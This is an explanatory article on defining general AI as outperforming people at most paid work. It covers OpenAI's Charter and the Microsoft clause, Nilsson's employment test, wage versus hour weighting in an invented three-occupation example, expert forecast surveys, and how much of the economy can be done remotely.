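# Economically valuable work as the definition of general AI

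## Defining general AI by the work people are paid to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is capable across most of what people can do. Under one influential family of definitions, an AI system is general when it outperforms people at most of the work they do for pay. The best-known version comes from OpenAI, whose Charter applies the term to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other versions set a different threshold or include only jobs that a person could do remotely.

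Checking a system against such a definition requires listing the work, testing the system on it and deciding how much each piece of work counts. The lists come mostly from government databases of occupations, and the weights come from wage statistics or the prices clients paid for real projects. Whether a system meets the definition therefore depends partly on what wages measure. Wages also change over time, partly because of automation.

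OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found its wording unchanged since at least March 2019. Important commitments have depended on that wording. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, typically when that project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI can keep this promise only if it can tell when AGI is near. Under a clause in its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft was also due to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Willison notes that a contract needs something more concrete than the Charter's definition. According to press reports, the two companies first used the ability to generate about $100 billion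 in profits as their test, and from October 2025 they relied on the judgment of an independent expert panel. In Willison's reading, the clause ceased to apply in April 2026, when the companies made their payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress.

People still judge new systems by the definition, even though the clause is gone. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that future observers may see Astra as the model that marked the arrival of AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reported his remark alongside the Charter's definition and noted that the company made no such formal claim in its launch materials. A critical newsletter piece, Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, added that those materials contained no score on GDPval,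 OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks. A high score would not have proved that AGI had arrived, as the newsletter concedes, but it would have been evidence about paid work. The results OpenAI presented included mathematics problems and unfamiliar puzzle games, which are only indirect evidence of whether a system meets the Charter's definition.

### A population of tasks, and a weight for each

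People don't generally call a chess program generally intelligent, however well it plays. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, but *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) points out that its builders could not have applied it to any other problem without substantial reprogramming. Adding more narrow skills does not obviously make a system general. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes a "Kludge AI" that a team has built by combining the best narrow programs of the day. It is superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. MIRI denies that this system is general, because it would not necessarily apply what it learned in one domain to another or cope with arbitrary new problems. But MIRI also observes that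 individual people are mediocre or worse at most tasks and far above average at only a few, so uneven ability alone cannot disqualify the machine. If performance is the test of generality, the test has to measure what share of tasks a system does well, which requires defining the full set of tasks.

The denominator is a population of tasks: all the tasks that matter to the claim, including those on which nobody has tested the system. Each task also needs a weight. Suppose a machine can draft a contract but cannot help a patient out of bed. Whether it can do "most" of those two things has no answer until somebody decides how much each one counts. A population of tasks together with its weights is a task distribution, and a system's overall score is its weighted average success:

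S = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the system's success on task i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the weight of that task. The weights add up to 1, so S also runs from 0 to 1. Leaving the weights out is still a choice, because it gives every task the same weight. The score then depends on how finely the list divides the work. If "draft a contract" is split into ten smaller tasks, contract drafting counts ten times as much.

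Labour-market weights make a task count in proportion to what employers pay for it. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) also uses a weighted sum, but its tasks are all the environments that a computer program can describe. Each environment's weight depends on the length of its shortest description rather than on what anyone would pay. If that description is K bits long, the weight is 2⁻ᴷ, so each additional bit halves it.

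Legg and Hutter had to give some environments more weight than others, because there are infinitely many and equal positive weights would not have a finite sum. They gave more weight to simpler environments, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence. Legg and Hutter also acknowledge that their complexity measure, K, cannot be computed exactly. Statisticians can look up wages, which makes wages convenient as weights but does not by itself justify using them.

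OpenAI uses more than one measure. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published since the Astra launch, proposes basing shared safety standards largely on perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a body of text, so a lower figure is better. It too is an average over a population, here passages of text, and whoever assembles the text decides what counts. Calculating it requires no wage data, but a low perplexity does not directly show whether a system can do a nurse's or an accountant's work.

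### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed testing machines on jobs in 2005, before OpenAI existed. In an *AI Magazine* article called "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", he wanted to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes by convincing people in conversation that it is human, with an "employment test". To pass, programs would have to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He suggested measuring progress by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*).

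That fraction is already a score of the form S, but its weights are unspecified. Occupations could be weighted equally, workers could be weighted equally, or jobs could be weighted by pay, and the same machine can score differently depending on the choice.

Nilsson first required programs to perform human jobs but then, according to MIRI, relaxed this to being able to automate them, whether or not anyone does. He did so partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as making buggy whips did. A test of capability can, at least in principle, take place before any employer has bought anything, whereas a test of actual automation would depend on prices, laws and employers' habits as well as on the machine.

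His abstract, which Adams and colleagues quote, contains a sentence close to the Charter's. Real human-level AI, he claimed, would necessarily imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". The Charter's drafters may or may not have had him in mind. His sentence, however, runs from intelligence to work: if a machine has human-level intelligence, then it can do most paid tasks. A definition like OpenAI's also needs the converse, that a machine which can do most paid tasks is thereby general, and the converse does not follow from the original. Nilsson himself seems to have seen a gap here. In the same abstract he argued against pursuing automation with special-purpose systems and for "educable" ones, which could learn any of thousands of jobs as a person does. A warehouse full of separate programs, one per job, might score very well on his fraction without being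 what he was after. (OpenAI's phrase "highly autonomous systems" does not clearly exclude the warehouse either.)

Others adopted the test but did not build it. Adams and colleagues took Nilsson's statement as a pragmatic goal for the field because they thought human intelligence too varied for any comprehensive, fine-grained measure. They based their roadmap to that goal on theories of child development, not on a list of occupations. MIRI came nearer to a working procedure by suggesting a canonical list of economically important jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. It ranked this test as harder than fooling judges in a half-hour conversation, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen or earning a university degree. MIRI conceded that the test is a little unfair, since probably no single person could pass every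 exam on a long list. But it argued that an unusually able person might pass nearly all of them given a lifetime of training for each, and that an AGI could train itself much faster.

What neither group supplied was the list itself, or any rule for deciding how much a truck driver's exam should count beside a surgeon's.

### Occupations, wages and the official survey

Later test-makers took their rule from labour statistics. An occupation is a category of jobs in which people do broadly the same work, such as lawyer or order clerk. A task is a piece of work within an occupation, and O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists tasks for each one. An occupation's wage bill is the number of workers in it times their average pay over a stated period. The official US source for both employment and pay figures is the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey,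 which covers about 830 occupations and samples about 1.1 million workplaces over three years.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics May 2025 Survey Methods* sets out the survey's rules, which determine what counts as paid work before any AI system is considered. The survey classifies jobs by the work people do, not by their training, so an engineer who works as a drafter counts as a drafter. Wages include tips and commissions but exclude overtime and the cost of benefits. The survey omits the self-employed, most of agriculture, the armed forces and anyone employed by a private household. Its figures therefore leave out freelance illustrators and nannies on a family's payroll, though both do economically valuable work by any ordinary reading of the phrase.

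A wage-weighted measure counts an hour of a home health or personal care aide's work about half as much as an average hour. These aides were the largest occupation in the United States in May 2024, with 4.0 million jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Home Health Line's *Home health aides among largest occupations in the U.S* (2025) reports from the same release that their mean wage was $16.82 an hour, or $34,990 a year, compared with $32.66 an hour across all occupations. Multiplying jobs by annual pay gives a wage bill of about $140 billion. That is probably too high, because the survey counts a part-time job as a whole job and calculates annual pay as if everyone worked 2,080 hours.

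A wage-weighted score is the average S when each occupation's weight is its share of total wages. OpenAI used the same wage statistics to build GDPval. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company took nine large industries and looked in each for the knowledge occupations with the highest total pay.

### An invented economy with three occupations

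This example illustrates the arithmetic with an invented economy of 70 workers in three occupations and invented results for the machine. The machine's success in each occupation is the share of the work that it does well enough to pass.

| Occupation | Workers | Hourly wage | Wage bill per hour | Weight | Machine's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 10 | $60 | $600 | 1/3 | 0.9 |
| Clerks | 20 | $30 | $600 | 1/3 | 0.8 |
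| Care aides | 40 | $15 | $600 | 1/3 | 0.1 |

The three wage bills total $1,800 an hour, and each occupation accounts for a third. The wage-weighted score is therefore (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.6, or 60%, so the machine passes if "most" means more than half.

The machine passes even though it fails at nine tenths of the care work. One hour of a developer's work counts as much as four hours of an aide's, so the 40 aides together count for no more than the 10 developers. A dispute throughout the subject is whether this weighting sensibly describes what the machine can do, or only what its abilities would currently sell for. Later sections return to these three occupations and change one thing at a time to see whether the machine still passes.

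## What "most", "outperform", "valuable" and "remote" commit the definition to

The machine in the three-occupation example scored 60% because each occupation counted in proportion to its wage bill. The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's Charter also allows other ways of counting, and the same machine fails under some of them. The table below changes only the unit of counting, and assumes that everyone works the same hours. For the count by task, suppose that a database lists 10 tasks for developers, 15 for clerks and 25 for care aides, and that the machine passes the same share of each occupation's tasks as it does of that occupation's work.

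| Unit | Calculation | Score | More than half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks on the list | (9 + 12 + 2.5) / 50 | 47% | No |
| Occupations | 2 / 3 | 67% | Yes |
| Hours | (9 + 16 + 4) / 70 | 41% | No |
| Wages | ($540 + $480 + $60) / $1,800 | 60% | Yes |

The machine passes when work is measured by wages and fails when it is measured by hours, because it is worst at the work that employs the most people and pays them least. Counting occupations requires a second threshold for how much of an occupation's work the machine must do before that occupation counts. The table uses half. At 85%, only the developers' work would qualify, and the machine would fail with one occupation out of three.

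The word "valuable" bears on the choice between hours and wages. It may simply separate paid work from everything else people do, in which case an aide's hour and a developer's hour are both in and count the same. Or it may mean that work counts more the more valuable it is, which leads to wage weights. OpenAI's sentence fits both readings. (It does not fit a third, on which only the best-paid work matters. That would need "the" before "most".)

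Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, applied the first sense of "valuable" without using the word. They asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 about all the tasks that humans currently do for pay. "Currently" matters because the list of paid tasks changes, and so do their prices; some definitions fix the value of work at 2020 levels for this reason. The median respondent thought that machines could already automate 21.5% of the tasks, and expected 40% in five years and 60% in ten, which put a bare majority less than a decade away. But the median forecast gave even odds of automating 90% of tasks only after 25 years, and 99% after 50. These forecasts are too old to use as dates now, but they show how much the predicted date depends on whether "most" means just over half or nearly all.

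### Whom the machine has to beat, and at what cost

OpenAI compares its systems with "humans" but gives no percentile. The bar can be much lower than "outperform" suggests. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, who judged AI output on more than 6,000 tasks based on O*NET. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds, the researchers expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, where success means "minimally sufficient quality". Work of that quality might satisfy an employer and still be worse than what the employee would have produced. The study also covered only text-based tasks that a language model can attempt,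 so these rates don't show how models would perform in the rest of the economy.

The three-occupation example used this lower pass mark. Suppose the machine must instead outperform the 90th-percentile worker in each occupation. It might do so on half of the developers' work, 30% of the clerks' and none of the aides'. Its wage-weighted score would then be (0.5 + 0.3 + 0) / 3, or about 27%, and it would clearly fail, even though the machine and the economy are the same as before.

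The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets the bar this high. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run.

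The word "every" makes the institute's test demanding. In the example, developers and clerks do non-physical work, and the machine's average across the two is 85%. Even at the original, lower pass mark, the machine would fail because it can do only 80% of the clerks' work and the test requires 90%. A single occupation below the threshold is enough to fail the test, whereas a small occupation hardly affects a weighted average.

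The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of it coming before 2039 and the same chance after 2065. Superforecasters had a median of 2047. The difference in bar can't account for all of the twenty years between the experts' median and the 2030 projection from Mertens and colleagues, because that projection extrapolates from test results, while the experts were giving an opinion about what a panel will one day agree on. The institute's post is also inconsistent about its bar. A footnote describes the event as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version is stricter about quality, since the top performer replaces the 90th percentile, but looser about coverage,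 since a system could fail entire occupations and still do the vast majority of tasks.

In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed a scale of levels rather than a single threshold for AGI, according to an overview of AGI definitions by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The lowest level, "Emerging", means matching unskilled people at non-physical tasks, and the highest, "Superhuman", means outperforming all skilled people. With this scale, people can report a system's level without deciding whether it is AGI. A contract or pledge that takes effect at AGI would still have to specify which level counts.

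The Charter sets no limit on cost, so as worded it would count a system that outperforms an accountant but costs a hundred times the accountant's salary. The Forecasting Research Institute allows a system to cost up to five times as much as a human. Other surveys, discussed below, ask when machines will do the work "better and more cheaply", which rules out any machine that costs more than the worker.

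If a definition also requires the machine to work more cheaply than people, wages enter the measure a second time, and the result depends on the labour market as well as the machine. Suppose the machine costs $20 to do what a person does in an hour. It undercuts the developer at $60 and the clerk at $30 but not the aide at $15, so it would not outperform the aide even if it did care work flawlessly. If clerks' pay fell to $18, the machine would stop outperforming clerks even though it had not got any worse.

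### "Highly autonomous"

A pocket calculator outperforms people at arithmetic, which is part of many jobs. It does not count towards AGI because somebody has to decide what to calculate, press the keys and use the answer. Business Standard similarly reads OpenAI's "highly autonomous" to mean that the system must be able to do the work without a person directing every action. This requirement is still vague, because a person can do a good part of the job without directing every action, as when a clerk hands over a file, lets the system draft twenty letters and then checks each one.

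The amount of help a tester allows can affect the test result more than the choice of system does. Suppose a system gets each step of a 20-step job right 95% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake spoils the job. If its mistakes are independent, the system working alone finishes correctly with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With a supervisor who corrects every mistake, it always finishes correctly. Reporting only one of these figures assumes a particular definition of "autonomous".

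Recent systems have improved on tests that involve long sequences of actions. According to company figures in Business Standard's account of the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating workflows with several steps. These results are evidence of growing autonomy, but they are success rates on fixed sets of computer tasks. Converting them into a share of paid work would require the weights that the rest of the definition is about.

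### Every task, or every occupation

The best evidence that small differences in wording matter comes from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues when machines would outperform people at everything. They worded the question in two ways. One version was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do any *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. In both versions, respondents were to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider whether automation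 was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

The aggregate forecast gave even odds that AI could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The other rounds show a similar gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, gave even odds of full automation of labour within 122 years. The newest round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, gives that round's forecast dates for the two questions.

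| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The order of the dates is stranger than the size of the gap. Respondents expect machines to be able to do every occupation half a century or more after they can do every task. But an occupation is presumably made up of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task.

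The gap also appears in the raw answers, so it does not come from the way the researchers combined them. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set of three, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average crossed 50%. A few extreme answers can pull such an average a long way. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw 2023 answers. Among respondents asked when the chance would reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years away for tasks and 70 for occupations. Among those asked for the probability by a fixed date, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

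Grace and colleagues say that they do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation likely to be among the last. Working through particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions. According to Portfolio, the reason was still unclear to the researchers after the 2024 round.

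The gap is therefore good evidence that AI researchers picture different things when they read "task" and "occupation", and poor evidence that the world will spend fifty-odd years between automating the last task and automating the last occupation. A forecast for AGI has the same problem when AGI is defined by work. The form of the answer also affects the forecast. In 2023, the aggregate date for every task was 17 years away when respondents gave years and 34 when they gave probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys.

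Adamczewski's remedy is to merge the two questions, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also found that people have reported the earlier, task-based date far more widely than the later one, so a merged figure would at least stop writers from picking the date they prefer. Readers still would not know which event the respondents had in mind. Both questions are also about all work rather than *most* of it, and the last few tasks could take a long time, as the 2018 conference-goers expected.

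The 2024 answers may also be unreliable as forecasts. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey drew its names.

### How much of the economy is remote

Some definitions avoid the trouble with physical work by leaving it out. A common shorthand for the result is "drop-in remote worker", meaning an AI system that a company could take on much as it takes on a new employee who works from home, with a login, a manager and a set of projects. "Remote" restricts the kind of work, while "drop-in" adds a separate and harder condition, since it implies that the company need not rebuild its procedures around the system. A system that could do every remote task in a firm, but only after engineers had spent a year reorganising the firm's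 files, would not meet that second condition.

The restriction to remote work excludes more than half of the labour market. Dingel and Neiman (2020) estimated in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. Those jobs pay more than average and, assuming equal hours across occupations, account for 46% of all wages.

Dingel and Neiman used O*NET's surveys of workers and ruled out remote work for an occupation if any one of 15 conditions applied. For example, its workers might spend most of their time walking or running, use email less than once a month, or rate operating vehicles or working directly with the public as very important. By this method, all computer and mathematical jobs can be done from home, as can 65% of office and administrative jobs, but only 5% of jobs for doctors, nurses and other healthcare practitioners can, and no construction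 jobs can. As a check, the two economists also rated occupations by hand, and their ratings agreed with each other in about 85% of cases.

A machine that did all of this remote work perfectly, and nothing else, would cover 37% of jobs and 46% of wages. Both shares fall short of "most", so the machine would not be AGI under a wage-weighted reading of the Charter. The true shares may be lower. Dingel and Neiman call their estimate an upper bound, because they excluded only jobs with features that plainly prevent home working. For instance, they counted 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home. Without the teachers, the share of jobs falls by about six percentage points.

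But whether a machine without a body can meet the definition depends on whether we count whole occupations or individual tasks. A nurse cannot work from home, yet part of a nurse's shift goes on records and messages that a remote machine might handle. To get from 46% of wages to a majority, the machine needs just over 4 of the remaining 54 percentage points, or about 7% of the work in the jobs that people cannot do from home, weighted by pay. One hour of such work in a twelve-hour shift would be enough if all those jobs included that much. If work is weighted by hours instead of pay, the machine would need to do about a fifth of the work in those jobs.

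Whether a machine meets the definition also depends on the place. Jobs that people can do from home account for 66% of wages in the San Jose area and 37% in Las Vegas, so a machine that could do all of these jobs perfectly, but no others, would meet the definition in San Jose but not in Las Vegas.

A definition that counts only remote work sets a far lower bar, because the excluded jobs drop out of the denominator. In the three-occupation example, dropping the aides raises the machine's score from 60% to 85%. In the United States, a machine would need to do only half of the remote work, worth about 23% of all wages, to reach "most" of it. That may be a reasonable thing to measure, but it is a much smaller claim than the Charter's, and a headline about "AGI" would not show the difference. Excluding *physical* work, as the Forecasting Research Institute does, draws a slightly different line.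 Someone who talks to customers at a counter all day does little physical work, but Dingel and Neiman would not class the job as one that can be done from home.

Wages also do not show how much an economy would produce if only its remote jobs were automated. In a summary for CEPR, a network of economists, Dingel and Neiman warned against reading their shares as shares of output, because jobs that people can do at home probably depend on jobs that they can't, and vice versa. For example, an architect's drawings are worth little without people to build from them.

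### From a profit target to an "AGI era"

The profit target of about $100 billion that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once used avoids all these choices. METR lists it among definitions based on economic effect rather than capability. Accountants can check a profit, but they can't check whether a system meets the standard of "most economically valuable work". However, a company's profit depends on its competition as well as on what its system can do. A firm could earn $100 billion from a narrow product with no close rival, and a firm with a fully general system could earn almost nothing if three competitors had one too. The expert panel that replaced the target made capability part of the test again, but it had to choose its own reading of each word.

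In April 2026, the month the contract clause lapsed, OpenAI also gave AGI less prominence in its new principles. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compares these with the company's 2018 Charter, which emphasized the long-term risks and safe development of AGI. In the new document, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writes more about the effects AI is already having and who will share in the prosperity it brings.

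AGI came up again at the launch of Astra on 3 September 2026. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report in *The New Stack* on the press briefing. Brockman granted that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* says that Altman had reportedly described AGI only days earlier as "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, an irrelevant marketing one. Siegler agrees that it is a marketing term and thinks Brockman was simply using it as one.

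Hindustan Times reports that Brockman believed Astra met the bar for AGI, and OpenAI's Charter, which still contains the promise to assist a rival that gets close, gives a rough standard for that. Astra works through a computer. If we count only whole occupations, then on Dingel and Neiman's figures such a system can account for at most about 46% of US wages, however good it is. Brockman could still be right if "work" means remote work, or if Astra can do enough of the desk tasks in nurses' and builders' jobs to make up the difference. He did not say which he meant in his reported remarks.

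## The argument for using paid work as the yardstick

The wording of OpenAI's Charter leaves many choices open, but there is a serious argument for its basic idea, which is to judge general AI by paid work. At its strongest, the argument has four premises:

1. Generality means success over a broad range of tasks.
2. Paid work is a broad range of tasks that AI researchers did not pick.
3. Payment shows that somebody wanted the result.
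4. Success at paid work bears on what AI will do to society.

Therefore, paid work is a good population of tasks for a measure of general AI.

The conclusion only concerns which tasks to include, so someone could accept it and still deny that each task should count in proportion to its pay. Others would start from a different set of tasks altogether, such as tests of human mental abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues used such tests for their 2025 definition of AGI, and Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also favours them.

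### Whether success at many tasks is enough

Many researchers treat generality as success across a wide range of tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, describes progress in AI as a rise in Legg and Hutter's score, which is expected performance over all computable tasks "or another very broad set of tasks". The tasks people are paid to do could be that other set.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objects that a score shows how skilled a system is but not how it became skilled. He argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like, either by building their own knowledge into it or by giving it more training data. One of his examples is a lookup table that stores situations along with the right action for each. In a new situation, the program copies the action stored for the most similar one. With enough stored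 situations, it could master any video game, but it would be no better than before at handling situations unlike those it had stored.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, since nobody is born knowing how to play, but a machine may have become good at chess in some other way. OpenAI Five beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, non-champion players had found reliable ways to beat it.

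Testing more tasks doesn't answer the objection if developers can prepare for each one in advance, as they can with O*NET's task statements, which are public.

A defender of the paid-work yardstick can reply that the economy is too large, and changes too quickly, for anyone to train a system on it task by task, so a system that succeeded at most paid work would have to be good at learning. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, makes a similar point when it says that nobody can optimise a system for every possible use in advance. But it concludes that a test of AGI should examine the ability to learn new skills directly. It does not suggest that a high score on a long list of tasks would prove that ability.

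### What AI companies can buy

AI companies are now trying something close to item-by-item training. A computer can check whether code runs, but few other kinds of work have such a clear test. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI, the companies have responded by paying professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that in October recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers.

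Mercor, one supplier of this labour, has more than 100,000 experts in its network and pays out over $4 million a day, according to company figures in Dagens PS's Swedish article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, puts average pay at around $125 an hour, which implies that the company buys about 11.7 million hours of expert work a year. If those hours were spread evenly over the 831 occupations in the official US wage statistics, each occupation would get about 14,000 hours a year, or nearly seven years of one person's full-time work.

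AI companies could also afford to spend far more. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on its test of economically valuable tasks, puts the combined pay of the 44 occupations tested at $3 trillion a year. That is about 2,000 times what Mercor pays out.

So the economy is small enough to train for, at least one occupation at a time, although Mercor's money is not spread evenly across occupations and written criteria would not teach a machine physical tasks such as lifting a patient. But seven years of expert work covers a tiny fraction of the situations that come up in an occupation, and a lookup table would need vastly more. If a model becomes good at legal work after a few thousand hours of lawyers' corrections, it must be generalising within legal work, as a trainee does.

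There is some evidence that models do this. Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*, an Arabic article on the same market, reports that projects in a specialism start to shrink once the model has learned the skill well enough. A speech and language consultant who worked with Mercor said that the model relied less on her expertise within a few weeks. Dagens PS reports that Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for a rival supplier, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then watches the latest version of ChatGPT answer them in half an hour. These are anecdotes from people who each see one field, but they fit poorly with the idea that the models only retrieve stored answers.

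The defender's claim that success across the economy would require learning that carries over from one occupation to others needs more support than this. A test would train a model in one field and compare its performance before and after on jobs for which nobody had bought data. The size of the market doesn't settle the matter. Foody, who has an interest in describing demand as high, says that AI companies want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. That could equally mean that skills don't carry over and companies have to buy each one separately, or that expert work is cheap for what it adds.

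### What a changing economy adds

The other half of the reply is that the economy keeps changing. Suppose two machines have the same wage-weighted score of 60% in the three-occupation example, but one learned each job from a thousand corrected examples and the other needed ten million. Now add a fourth occupation, 15 inspectors paid $40 an hour, whose wage bill of $600 equals each of the others. Until a machine learns to inspect, its score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0) / 4, or 45%, and it fails. The quick learner might reach 90% success at inspection within a month, raising its score to 67.5%. The slow one would keep failing until its developers collected millions of examples.

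This works only if the testers add the new occupation promptly, and real economies rarely add work worth a quarter of the wage bill all at once. If new tasks made up 1% of the wage bill each year and the slow learner took a year to master them, the two machines' scores would never differ by more than about one percentage point. A wage-weighted average is therefore a weak test of learning even in a changing economy. Testers would find out more by reporting success on new tasks separately. Morris and colleagues recommend a "living benchmark" that people keep adding tasks to, and Chollet insists that neither the system nor its developers should have seen the test tasks before.

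Despite his objection, Chollet accepts that task performance is a good measure when the task itself is the goal. An employer who wants contracts drafted has no particular reason to care how many examples the machine needed. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, expresses doubt that efficient learning captures the whole intuitive notion of intelligence, though it accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of it. Someone could reasonably call a machine general because it can already do almost everything, even if it learned inefficiently. But if "general" is supposed to imply that the machine can handle work nobody has prepared it for, a high average score on familiar work is not enough.

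### Tasks that buyers chose

Researchers have a poor record of choosing tasks that reveal general ability. In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell listed the abilities he thought chess involved, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Chollet points out that people do use these abilities to play chess, but that Deep Blue won without them. Researchers are also tempted to choose tasks they can score automatically.

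Employers and clients pay for work because they want something done, such as a roof repaired or a tax return filed, and most of the resulting occupations are older than any serious attempt to automate them. A list of paid work is therefore unlikely to favour or handicap machines by design. It also covers a much wider variety of activities than a typical AI test. Researchers still have some influence over what is tested when they draw a sample from the list. GDPval, for instance, includes only occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital.

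Paid work may be less varied than a list of job titles suggests. For *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) asked 410 employees, in fields from warehousing to programming, which mental abilities their main activities required. For each activity, each person chose five abilities from a list of 18 and divided 100 points among them. The answers converged on what the researchers call "a shared cognitive core". Some convergence was to be expected, because the researchers had deliberately listed abilities that nearly all adults have and left out specialist skills. Still, if lawyers and warehouse workers use much the same abilities, 800 occupations provide fewer than 800 independent tests of generality.

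Payment is evidence that a task matters to someone. An employer who pays for a report gives up money that could have bought something else, which is better evidence that they want the report than a survey answer would be. Unpaid work may matter to people too. Morris and colleagues say the economic value of some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may be hard to define. They accept that wages might capture these abilities indirectly, since creative people sell books and films and emotionally intelligent people may become successful chief executives. But they doubt that economic value covers everything people mean by intelligence.

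Even if payment is a good reason to include a task, the size of the payment may be a bad guide to how much the task should count. Whether it is depends on how wages are set, which is an empirical question about labour markets.

### Ability before adoption

Morris and colleagues hold that a system should qualify as AGI once it has shown that it can do the required tasks, even if nobody uses it. They see a problem with OpenAI's definition, because a system seems to produce economic value only when somebody uses it, and there may be legal, ethical or social reasons not to.

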